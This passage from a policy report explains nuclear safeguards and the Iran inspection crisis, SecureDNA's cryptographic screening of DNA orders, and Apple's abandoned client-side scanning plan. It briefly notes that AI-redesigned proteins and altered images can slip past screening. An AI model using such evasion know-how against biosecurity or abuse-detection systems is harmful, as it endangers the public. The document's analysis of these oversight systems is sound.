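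Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad where the inspectors had been checking the declared fuel. Weapons scientists worked in other buildings on the site while the inspectors visited their strategic points and found the accounts in order. Their findings were correct, but the agreed checks did not cover material and equipment that Iraq had never declared.

The 1972 text did allow the agency to request a special inspection elsewhere if it thought a state's information was inadequate. But the agency needed grounds for the request, and its routine audits seldom produced any. When it asked North Korea in 1993 for access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty.

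### What the Additional Protocol added

Governments spent the next few years working out what further powers inspectors needed. In May 1997 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can sign alongside its existing safeguards agreement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocol's aim as providing assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

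| | 1972 model agreement | What the Additional Protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material, and the design of plants that handle it | Uranium mines, fuel research without nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Routine access | Strategic points in declared plants | Any place on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and further places where the agency wants environmental samples |
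| Usual notice | From 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting |

The new visits, called complementary access, would have let inspectors at Tuwaitha ask to enter the building next door that same afternoon. But the Protocol bars inspectors from checking the wider declarations mechanically or systematically, and when something looks inconsistent, the agency normally has to give the state a chance to explain it first. The state can also ask for managed access, which lets it negotiate what to shroud, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

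Environmental sampling lets inspectors detect work that has already stopped. Enrichment releases uranium particles too small to see, which settle on walls and floors and are hard to clean away. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles. If a particle is more highly enriched than anything the state has declared producing, the state needs to explain it, though the cause may not be undeclared enrichment. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the agency later found that the evidence largely supported this.

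Of the 188 states without nuclear weapons, 137 (73 per cent) had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force by the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither.

Some small states are also exempt from most routine inspections because they hold little or no nuclear material. According to the IAEA, its board decided in 2005 that the original exemption was a weakness and approved a stricter version. Fifteen states still had the original version at the end of 2024, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about their compliance.

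### The dispute over judging a whole state

Wider declarations gave the agency much more information, which it had to decide how to use. Under the older method, it set inspection effort mainly by the type and amount of material in each plant, so countries with large civilian industries received many inspections even if nobody suspected them. Under the newer "state-level concept", analysts consider the country as a whole, combining its declarations and inspection results with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments.

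The analysts start by listing the ways the country could obtain material for a bomb. A state with power reactors might divert spent fuel and extract the plutonium in a hidden plant. A state with centrifuge expertise might build a secret enrichment plant and feed it undeclared uranium. For each route, the agency decides which steps it most needs to detect and plans its inspections around them. By the end of 2018 it had prepared such plans for 130 states, which together held 97 per cent of the relevant nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019).

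Iraq provides the main argument for this method. Even a careful audit of declared plants cannot find an undeclared one, so inspectors need other information to know where to look. Their budget is also limited, so recounting fuel in a country with no plausible route to a bomb leaves less time for inspections elsewhere.

Russia led the objections in the early 2010s, and several other governments shared its concerns. An audit uses the same arithmetic for every country, but a judgement about a whole country can depend on who makes it and what they think of its government. Critics feared that the agency would treat Western allies leniently and question their rivals endlessly. They objected most strongly to intelligence from other states, because a government that wants its enemy inspected has a reason to exaggerate or invent evidence, and the accused government may never see that evidence.

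The worry about invented evidence is reasonable. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the agency received documents purportedly showing that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger, and its experts found they were forged. But foreign information has also led inspectors to real evidence. In 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad in Iran as a secret nuclear store, and inspectors who took samples there the next year found uranium particles. The agency can physically check such a tip, so intelligence is much safer as a reason to inspect a site than as proof of guilt.

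The IAEA (2014) tried to reassure the critics in a document for its board. It promised that the concept created no new rights or obligations, that the agency would not discriminate between states, and that accounting for nuclear material would remain at the core of safeguards. The factors it would consider were mostly technical, such as a country's nuclear facilities and the agency's experience of inspecting them. This made the method less open-ended, but outsiders still cannot check most of the judgements. The agency answers to its board and keeps much of the evidence confidential to protect the states it inspects.

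### Iran from 2015 to 2026

Iran accepted the widest version of this monitoring, which later collapsed almost entirely. In July 2015 it agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the agreement took effect in January 2016. Iran capped its enrichment at 3.67 per cent uranium-235, applied the Additional Protocol and gave inspectors fuller access to workshops that made centrifuge parts than the Protocol alone required.

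The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to abandon its own commitments a year later. According to a timeline by KVIA, an American television station, Iran gave notice that it would stop applying the additional monitoring measures from 23 February 2021. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear plants, but they could no longer demand complementary access or monitor centrifuge production.

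Meanwhile, the agency was pressing Iran about older nuclear work. UN News (2025) reports that Iran gave no technically credible explanation for uranium particles at Turquzabad and two other undeclared sites. The agency concluded that all three sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025, its board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

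Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September, then renounced them in November after the board demanded more information. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes these events and what the agency still did not know by June 2026. Reports from that autumn describe little change.

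| What inspectors want to check | Their access by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Visits in June and September 2026 |
| Ten other declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not affect | No visits since February 2026 |
| Seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material | No access since the attacks of June 2025 |
| A fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Never inspected, precise location unknown |
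| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 |
| Undeclared sites, under the Additional Protocol | No access since February 2021 |

The Isfahan plant shows how badly timing can disrupt inspections. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). Diplomats suspect that the plant is inside a tunnel complex. Satellite images have shown vehicles near the entrance but cannot reveal their cargo.

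The most serious gap concerns uranium that inspectors had once counted. The IAEA estimates that just before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes that over 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it cannot confirm this. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) gives one month as the goal for detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium, and that month ended in July 2025.

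In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, Russia, China and Iran said full inspections could resume only after hostilities ended and Iran received guarantees against further attacks, Vestnik Kavkaza reported in *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*.

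The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has also kept inspectors out of undamaged facilities, which bomb damage cannot explain, although fear of another attack might. The agency acknowledged in November that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and it proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections. Its statement means that the material is unverified, not that the agency has found Iran to be building a bomb.

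### Widening by consent

The Additional Protocol extended the agency's coverage well beyond nuclear material to research, factories and neighbouring buildings. It differs from ordinary function creep because the purpose was still to find nuclear weapons work, which Iraq had shown the old method could miss. Governments could match each new power, such as access to other buildings on a declared site, to a known gap.

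They also negotiated the text openly and published it, so that before deciding whether to sign, every state could read what inspectors would be allowed to do. Brazil has not signed and opposes making the Protocol a standard for all states. South Africa wants every state to adopt it but accepts that it is voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a draft from a conference of treaty members that calls signing a "sovereign decision" and describes the Protocol as a legal obligation once it is in force.

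The agency's staff developed the state-level concept outside this process, as a way of using powers they already had, and no government had to ratify it. That helps explain why it caused more suspicion than the Protocol, even though the Protocol gave inspectors far more new rights.

Requiring consent also leaves gaps where monitoring may matter most. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2006 and again in 2021. A state that ratifies the Protocol has no simple legal way to drop it while remaining in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To leave the treaty, the state must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council, which at least warns other governments.

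## Screening DNA orders against a hidden list of hazards

Laboratories order DNA by sending a company a text file of genetic letters, and the company sends back the molecule. The company cannot fill an order without knowing the exact sequence, so unlike nuclear inspectors, it does not have to worry about undeclared material. Before making anything, it can compare the file with a list of dangerous sequences. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes such suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge of biology and the ability to use it.

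The worry became concrete in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, put the 2002 price of synthetic DNA at more than $10 per base pair (one letter of the sequence) and say it has since fallen more than a thousandfold. They also estimate that companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which agree to screen orders, monitor 80 per cent of global synthesis.

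Screening has to keep both the customer's order and the hazard list secret. An order may contain the sequence of an unpatented drug, so customers do not want an outside screening service to read it. An attacker who could read the hazard list would learn what the screening checks for, and a readable list might also draw attention to a newly discovered threat. The supplier and the screening service therefore need to compare their data without showing it to each other.

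### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

Baum and colleagues built SecureDNA, a free system for this screening. The supplier's software cuts each order into overlapping windows of 30 or 42 letters, so a gene of 1,000 letters contains 971 windows of 30. It also translates the DNA into protein and checks windows of 20 amino acids. The hazard list contains windows of the same lengths, including predicted variants of some hazards. The developers removed windows that also occur in harmless organisms. The software then only has to look for exact matches.

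Hashing is the simplest way to hide the windows, but someone could recover short windows, like phone numbers, by hashing every possible value. A window of 30 letters has about a billion billion possible values, which ten thousand machines, each computing a billion hashes a second, could try in less than two days. Adding a secret key to the calculation does not help if the supplier and the database both have to know it.

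SecureDNA gives the key to neither of them. It uses secret sharing to split the key among several key servers. The check then works as follows:

1. The supplier's software converts each window into a number and disguises it by raising it to a random power.
2. The software sends the disguised number to the key servers, and each one raises it to a power based on its share of the key.
3. The software multiplies the replies together and removes its own disguise, which leaves the window's number raised to the power of the whole key.
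4. The software sends this result to a database server, which compares it with a hazard list that went through the same process.
5. The database server answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

An example with small numbers helps explain why the disguise can be removed without affecting the result. Suppose all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23, the window's number is 4, and the key is 7. The supplier chooses 3 as its random power, computes 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, and sends the remainder, 18. Two key servers split the key, with one holding 4 and the other 3. The first computes 18<sup>4</sup> and returns the remainder, 4. The second computes 18<sup>3</sup> and returns 13. The supplier multiplies these to get 52, which leaves a remainder of 6.

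To remove the disguise, the supplier raises 6 to the power 4 and gets 8. This is also the remainder of 4<sup>7</sup>, so the supplier has applied the key without seeing it. The method works because cubing a number and then raising the result to the power 4 gives the number's twelfth power, which always equals the original number with the numbers used here. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards.

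The design that Baum and colleagues illustrate has five key servers, any three of which can do the calculation. Two can go offline without stopping the service, and a thief who breaks into two learns nothing about the key. The system regularly replaces the servers' shares of the key, so a thief would have to break into three servers between replacements.

| | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
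|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The order, and whether any part of it matches | The key and the rest of the hazard list |
| Key servers | How many windows the supplier sends | The order, the hazard list and the result |
| Database server | The number of windows, which scrambled entries match, and possibly whether two orders share a window | The sequences in the order and on the list |

A dishonest user could still try to reconstruct the list by submitting guesses. The key servers therefore limit each user to roughly the number of windows a real supplier would need to process. At ten billion windows a year, trying every possible window of 30 letters would take more than 100 million years. SecureDNA also records how many matches each user's certificate produces, so that staff can spot unusual patterns. These records give the operator a little more information about its users than the cryptography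 alone would.

After each check, the database server sends the supplier a signed and dated receipt stating how many windows the server checked and which version of the list it used. If someone later misuses the DNA, the supplier can use the receipt to show that it screened the order, but not that the list was accurate or complete.

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses in how parts of the system confirm one another's identity, but did not break the cryptography. The developers corrected the main weakness in a later version and said that they also rely on monitoring to catch misuse.

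### The trial on real orders

Baum and colleagues tested the system on over 150,000 separate DNA sequences, totaling more than 67 million base pairs, that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. About 61 million base pairs were for biological research, and 6 million stored digital data.

The system found no match in 96 per cent of the sequences. It flagged about 0.9 per cent (the paper gives both 0.91 and 0.86) and denied 0.41 per cent. Most of the other matches were with entries that the developers had kept in the test list for analysis but would remove in normal use, because harmless organisms share them. A further 0.45 per cent matched pieces of DNA that came from a virus or a regulated organism but are now used routinely in laboratories.

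The team checked for false alarms by comparing every flagged gene with public databases, using a standard search program called BLAST, and labelling the results by hand. They found no coincidental matches; every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. None of the DNA used for data storage raised a flag. This improves on older software, which often flags unrelated genes that people then have to sort out.

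But a flag can be biologically correct even when the customer is innocent. The suppliers had already accepted these orders, and nothing suggests that any customer meant harm, so in that sense the roughly 600 denied sequences were probably all false positives. Of the sequences with a relevant match, 18 per cent came from related viruses that were not on the hazard list and were denied because they resembled something more dangerous.

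Many of the denied sequences seemed to be variants of one gene that a single customer had ordered repeatedly. Baum and colleagues therefore estimate that the system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. Human staff could follow up on that many, unlike the 100,000 false alarms in the earlier example of monitoring a whole country.

The computing for the prototype cost about $8,000 a year, enough to screen ten billion base pairs, or less than a tenth of a cent for a gene of 1,000 base pairs. The developers estimate that another $50,000 of hardware would be enough to screen all the DNA synthesized worldwide for the next five years. These figures exclude the cost of staff to maintain the list.

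The developers ran the trial themselves, and confidentiality agreements protect the orders, so anyone who wanted to repeat it would need the suppliers' consent. The percentages also measure only how often the system interfered with ordinary orders. To test detection, the team used separate sets of sequences, one of which covered every species on the American, European Union and Australia Group control lists. (The Australia Group is a set of countries that coordinate their export controls.)

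### Exemptions for authorised laboratories

Vaccine researchers often have good reason to order DNA from dangerous organisms. Suppliers may now phone a customer's biosafety officer, who is responsible for laboratory safety at the customer's institution, to ask whether the customer has permission. SecureDNA replaces the call with an exemption token, a digitally signed permit that the researcher submits with the order.

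Suppose a laboratory is developing a poultry vaccine and needs DNA from dangerous strains of bird flu. A researcher selects those strains from a menu and requests an exemption from the biosafety officer, who signs the request with a certificate from a higher authority. The laboratory's members can then order the approved DNA, but only for delivery to its registered address. Each user must prove their identity with a physical security key or a one-time code. When someone uses the exemption, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department.

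The permit is narrow, so a laboratory approved for ordinary influenza cannot use it to order sequences unique to the 1918 pandemic strain, which need a separate exemption. But the arrangement depends on the officers who sign, and a careless or dishonest one could give someone access to a hazardous sequence. The notifications make this easier to discover afterwards.

### Who controls the list

SecureDNA's list includes pathogens and toxins under American, European Union, Chinese and Australia Group export controls. It also covers all known viruses that spread between people or make them ill, and viruses that scientists have described as potential causes of a pandemic. Each entry has a regional tag, so the same order can produce different screening results in different countries.

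The organisation's staff add most entries. They receive automatic alerts about new threats and changes to government lists, and they can add a temporary entry at once while they prepare a more precise one. They can also remove an entry if later research shows the threat is no longer credible. Baum and colleagues don't mention any outside body that has to approve these changes.

The system is designed so that no single party can read the whole list. The database server holds only scrambled entries, and the developers published all their code except the part that generates the list. In practice the secrecy is weaker, because every entry at the time of the 2024 paper concerned a publicly known hazard. A customer whose order matched an entry could also see which hazard it matched. The developers told Sherman and colleagues that hiding the list mattered mainly for the few new hazards not yet widely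 known. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, and pointed out that a much simpler system would be enough if the list did not need to be secret.

Baum and colleagues hope eventually to accept entries for threats that are not yet public, known only to the scientist who reports the threat and one approved curator. This could protect people from a danger without publicizing it. But if a curator added something that was not a biological hazard, such as a competitor's gene, the cryptography would hide that too. Customers might notice unexplained denials, but they could not inspect the list to find the cause. Requiring several independent curators to agree on each secret entry would reduce this risk, just as splitting the key does.

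Control of the wider system is also more concentrated than control of the key. Sherman and colleagues describe the SecureDNA Foundation, based in Switzerland, as the single root of trust. It issues the certificates on which all the others depend and releases the software. Someone therefore has to trust or audit the foundation, no matter how many servers share the key.

A laboratory that disagrees with a denial has different recourse depending on where the DNA is made. If it ordered from a commercial supplier, the system's answer is only advice, and the supplier's staff can still fill the order. If it uses a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA inside the laboratory, the denial is final unless the researcher gets an exemption. A biosafety officer can approve a one-time exemption, even for a harmless sequence that matches by accident. Neither remedy removes a mistaken entry from the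 list, so the next laboratory to request the same sequence will have the same problem.

### Screening with published lists

Most suppliers use a more open method. Under a US framework issued in 2024, a sequence was of concern if its closest match was an organism or toxin on the government's list of regulated agents or, for foreign orders, on the export-control list. Center for Health Security (2025) notes an exception for sequences that are also found in identical form in an unregulated organism. Suppliers could choose their own software and set aside sequences with no known risk.

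Anyone can read a published list, so a scientist can argue publicly that an organism does not belong on it, and a court can decide whether a supplier followed the rules. The disadvantages are that officials may be slow to add a new threat and that anyone can see what is missing from the list.

A human reviewer can recognise an obvious mistake or ask a customer to explain an order, but has to read the sequence to do so. Baum and colleagues say the relative cost of human review rises as suppliers sell more DNA.

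Combining the two methods seems easiest to defend. The organisms' names could be public and open to challenge, while the exact windows and variants stay hidden. SecureDNA's list came close to this in 2024. Keeping the names secret too would require much stronger oversight than the developers have described.

### Sequences that no list contains

List-based screening works best on hazards that are already known. AI protein-design tools worsen this limitation because a new sequence may do the same job as a known one without closely resembling it. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that screening software could miss some AI-redesigned proteins in computer tests. They did not show that the proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

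The US framework tried to address this by requiring suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported 11 days before the change that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

Baum and colleagues expect protein design to weaken screening gradually, though they think screening could restrict access to pandemic agents for many years. They suggest keeping encrypted records of past orders and dividing the keys among trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search old orders for a hazard that nobody had recognised at the time. This would make attackers easier to trace, but the system would permanently store records of harmless orders that it would otherwise discard,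 and their secrecy would depend on the key holders refusing every request made for a less serious reason.

### The law in late 2026

Sherman and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no laws or standards required suppliers to screen for dangers. The White House moved the United States closer to a requirement on 5 November 2026, when it replaced the 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. The rules take full effect in October 2027 and do not cover private buyers, although many suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone.

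Approved suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. They must also send orders above a short minimum length through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for recognising them, and it will test screeners and suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

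An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's developers, welcomed the policy but expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, whom SecureDNA also relies on to approve its exemptions.

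None of the duties that NTI lists requires a screener to work without reading the order. One may make private screening harder: verified screeners will have to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, whereas the old framework asked only suppliers to report suspicious ones. A screener like SecureDNA cannot read the sequence, so it could report a match but would need the supplier to provide the details. The effect on privacy also depends on what counts as a flagged order. If the FBI received everything that SecureDNA flagged in its trial, it would collect a large file on legitimate virus research.

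Public oversight of the results may be limited as well. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want at least 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want officials to limit what they reveal about individual suppliers so that an attacker could not easily tell which ones might let an order through. That is sensible security, but customers and voters would have to trust the agency about which suppliers had failed.

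The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the security of DNA synthesis across the whole market. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the bill provides for audits and fines of up to $750,000, and would require suppliers to support a privacy-preserving method of detecting hazards across separate orders. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). By mid-November, neither the Senate bill nor a related House bill had passed. The November policy remains an executive one, which a later president could change.

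Rules in one country cannot control suppliers elsewhere, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules may spread screening further than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

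## Scanning private images for known abuse material

Unlike a DNA supplier, which has to read an order to fill it, a company can store or carry photographs without looking at them. But it may be the only party able to notice that a customer is collecting images of child sexual abuse. Since 2009, many companies have compared users' uploads with lists of abuse images already identified by child-protection organisations. They do this on their own servers, which requires being able to read every photograph. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, makes this kind of check impossible.

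In August 2021 Apple proposed moving the comparison to the user's phone, a method called client-side scanning. No large company has published a more developed plan for a narrow search of private data. The plan was for iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo store, which the company could already read. The scan would have covered every American user who uploaded photos there, and Apple designed its cryptography to reveal almost nothing about nearly all of them.

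### How Apple's scan would have worked

An ordinary hash can't match an altered copy of a known picture, because cropping the picture by even one pixel changes the hash completely. Apple built a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, which gives the same result for pictures that look alike. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a photograph keeps its hash if someone crops it slightly, resizes it or turns it black and white.

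The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that a neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, which work like coordinates on a map where similar pictures lie close together. Fixed lines divide the map, and the software records a 0 or a 1 for each line, depending on which side the picture falls. Two copies of the same photograph almost always fall on the same side of every line.

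The rest of the process hides the list from the user and the user's photographs from Apple. In slightly simplified form, it has six steps:

1. Apple collects hashes of known abuse images from child-protection organisations. It converts each hash into a number *x*, raises it to a secret power *a*, and stores the scrambled results in a table on every phone.
2. Before the phone uploads a photograph, it computes the NeuralHash and uses it to pick one position in the table. Every position contains something, so the phone cannot tell whether the photograph matches.
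3. The phone chooses a random power *b* and raises the scrambled entry to it, which gives *x*<sup>*ab*</sup>. It uses this number as the key to lock a "safety voucher", a small encrypted file that it uploads with the photograph.
4. The phone also converts the photograph's own hash into a number *y*, and sends Apple *y*<sup>*b*</sup>. Apple raises this to its secret power and gets *y*<sup>*ab*</sup>. If the photograph matches the entry, *x* and *y* are the same number, so Apple has the key. If not, the voucher stays locked.
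5. Inside the voucher is a second locked layer, which holds a small copy of the photograph and its hash. Apple can open this layer only when the account has produced enough matches.
6. An Apple employee looks at the small copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. The user can appeal.

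Step 5 uses a form of threshold secret sharing. Any two points determine a straight line, so if a key is the height where a line crosses the vertical axis, two points reveal it and one reveals nothing. More complicated curves need more points. Each matching voucher gives Apple one point on a curve specific to that user's account. Apple's summary gave no threshold, but its software chief, Craig Federighi, put it at 30, according to a participant in the forum thread *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children*.

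The one remaining leak was that Apple could have counted an account's matches before they reached the threshold, because the outer lock opens at every match. To obscure the count, phones would occasionally have sent dummy vouchers that behaved like matches.

Apple published assessments by outside cryptographers. Bellare, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, confirmed that photographs outside the database would stay invisible and that users would not learn what the database contained. Pinkas, in an assessment with the same title, stated that the system could reveal no information about images that were not abuse material. Pinkas's claim is true only if the hash never produces a false match and the database contains only abuse material. The cryptography guarantees that Apple sees only matches, but not that every match is abuse material.

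### What the one-in-a-trillion claim rested on

Apple said that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. Its first summary did not show the calculation, but a second document later that month described the evidence. Apple had tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not abuse material and found three false matches. It then assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, more than 30 times higher than in the test, and used that rate to set the threshold.

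The threshold of 30 matches provides most of the protection against false alarms. Someone with a million photographs would expect one false match at the assumed rate. If false matches occur independently, the chance of 15 or more is below one in a trillion, and the chance of 30 is far smaller. But false matches may cluster when a library contains similar photographs, such as hundreds of pictures of the same child on the same beach. The wide margin allowed for some of this, although nobody outside Apple could test how much.

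The calculation also covers only accidental matches. Researchers later showed that people could deliberately make unrelated images share a NeuralHash, and could alter an image so that it no longer matched. Apple had planned for deliberate false matches. Its servers would apply a second, independent perceptual hash to the small copies before any employee saw them, according to an Apple description quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork.

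### The objections and Apple's retreat

*Crypto in Context*, a paper on the social side of cryptographic design, notes that few people questioned the security proofs for Apple's image-scanning system, although critics attacked the system itself.

The fullest criticism came from 14 computer scientists, several of whom had invented parts of modern cryptography. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued that client-side scanning can fail, that offenders can evade it and that governments can abuse it. They also denied that running the scan on the phone protects the user. They considered it bulk interception spread across everyone's devices, because the software examines people who aren't suspected of anything.

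Critics of Apple's plan worried most about function creep. A government that wanted to find people who shared a banned cartoon would only need to get the cartoon's hash onto the list the scanner checks. Apple's decision to scan only photographs being uploaded to iCloud was a policy that a later software update could change. A server that scans uploads can search only what people send to it, whereas a scanner on the phone runs on the same device that holds their private notes and unsent messages.

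Apple replied that it would refuse any government's demand to add other images. It would ship the same table to every phone, so nobody could target one country, and it would publish a fingerprint of the table so that users could check their copy. Its employees would also review matches before Apple reported them, so they would see any images that weren't abuse material. These measures would have made secret tampering harder. The promise to refuse is weaker, because Apple obeys the laws of the countries where it sells phones. In 2018 it moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company in China to comply with Chinese law.

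Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. It said companies could protect children without searching through personal data. In August 2023, its head of user privacy explained the decision more fully in a letter to a child-safety group that wanted the plan revived. He wrote that scanning would create new ways for thieves to steal data, and that searching for one kind of content would invite demands to search for others, an objection Apple had dismissed two years earlier.

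Apple kept a more modest feature from the same announcement. Software on a child's phone can recognise a sexually explicit picture in the Messages app, blur it and warn the child. In Apple's original description, parents could also receive an alert, but Apple would see nothing.

### Who decides what is on the list

Any system of this kind depends on its list of hashes. NCMEC is a private non-profit, but American companies must by law report apparent abuse material to it, and the federal government provides much of its funding. Its analysts review reported files, and more than one must agree that an image meets the legal definition before the image's hash joins the list. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity funded largely by internet companies, does similar work under British law. Its analysts grade images by severity, and it also takes hashes from a British police database.

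Auditors have checked both organisations. In 2023 NCMEC hired Concentrix, a business services company, to check its list against the American legal definition. The auditors examined more than half a million images and videos and found that 99.99 per cent met the definition. This is a strong result, but NCMEC chose the auditor, and the audit does not cover entries added later.

In Britain, Ken Macdonald, a former head of the public prosecution service, published a review of the IWF's compliance with human rights law in 2014. He concluded that its work complied but recommended that a retired judge lead its inspections, and the IWF accepted. Such an inspector can question the standards as well as the accuracy of individual entries.

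The IWF's best-known mistake involved a different list, which contains web addresses for internet providers to block. In December 2008 it added the Wikipedia article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 rock album whose cover showed a naked girl. British readers could not open the page, and many could not edit Wikipedia at all. The IWF withdrew the entry after four days. Readers noticed this mistake because it blocked a page, but a wrong entry in a hidden list of image hashes has no visible effect until an investigator contacts someone.

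Apple's main protection against bad entries was to use only hashes supplied by at least two organisations working under different governments. If NCMEC had 1,000 entries, a foreign partner had 600 and the two lists shared 400, only those 400 would reach the phones. An American agency that slipped a political image on to NCMEC's list would also have to get it on to a foreign list for its hash to reach the phones.

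The two-list rule works well against one corrupt organisation or one hostile government, but it is much weaker against allies who want the same entry added. Child-protection organisations also routinely exchange hashes, so an entry could appear on two lists even if only one team of analysts had examined the picture. To prevent this, Apple would have needed to require each organisation to examine the picture separately, which is slower and means more people have to look at each image.

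### Proving things about a secret list

Publishing the list would solve the problem of hidden entries, but offenders could then check which of their images they could share without detection, and people could use the hashes to construct harmless-looking pictures that the system would flag. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) introduces ways to prove certain facts about the list while keeping it secret.

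The first proof concerns the origin of the scrambled table. Child-protection groups sign the entries they approve, and the company proves that every entry in the table carries the required signatures. The company then could not add entries on its own, and users would no longer have to take its word that two organisations had agreed to them.

The second shows that a particular lawful image is not on the list. Suppose a newspaper fears that its photograph of a protest was included. In a system like Apple's, the company can scramble the photograph's hash with its secret power *a* and attach a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same power for the table. Anyone can then check that the result is not in the table, without learning *a* or unscrambling any other entry.

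The third guarantees that users whose innocent images produced a false match will eventually find out, though someone may already have looked at their photographs by then. Most monitoring systems do not tell users about false matches.

None of these protocols can prove that the listed images show child abuse. Someone has to look at the images to establish that, so the public still relies on the groups that sign. If all of them approved a political image, the first proof would still succeed, and the second would expose the entry only if someone thought to ask about that image. A dishonest contributor could also alter a genuine abuse image so that it shares a hash with a lawful one, and every group could then approve the entry in good faith. Someone would discover the match only by checking the lawful image.

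### How the terrorist-content list grew

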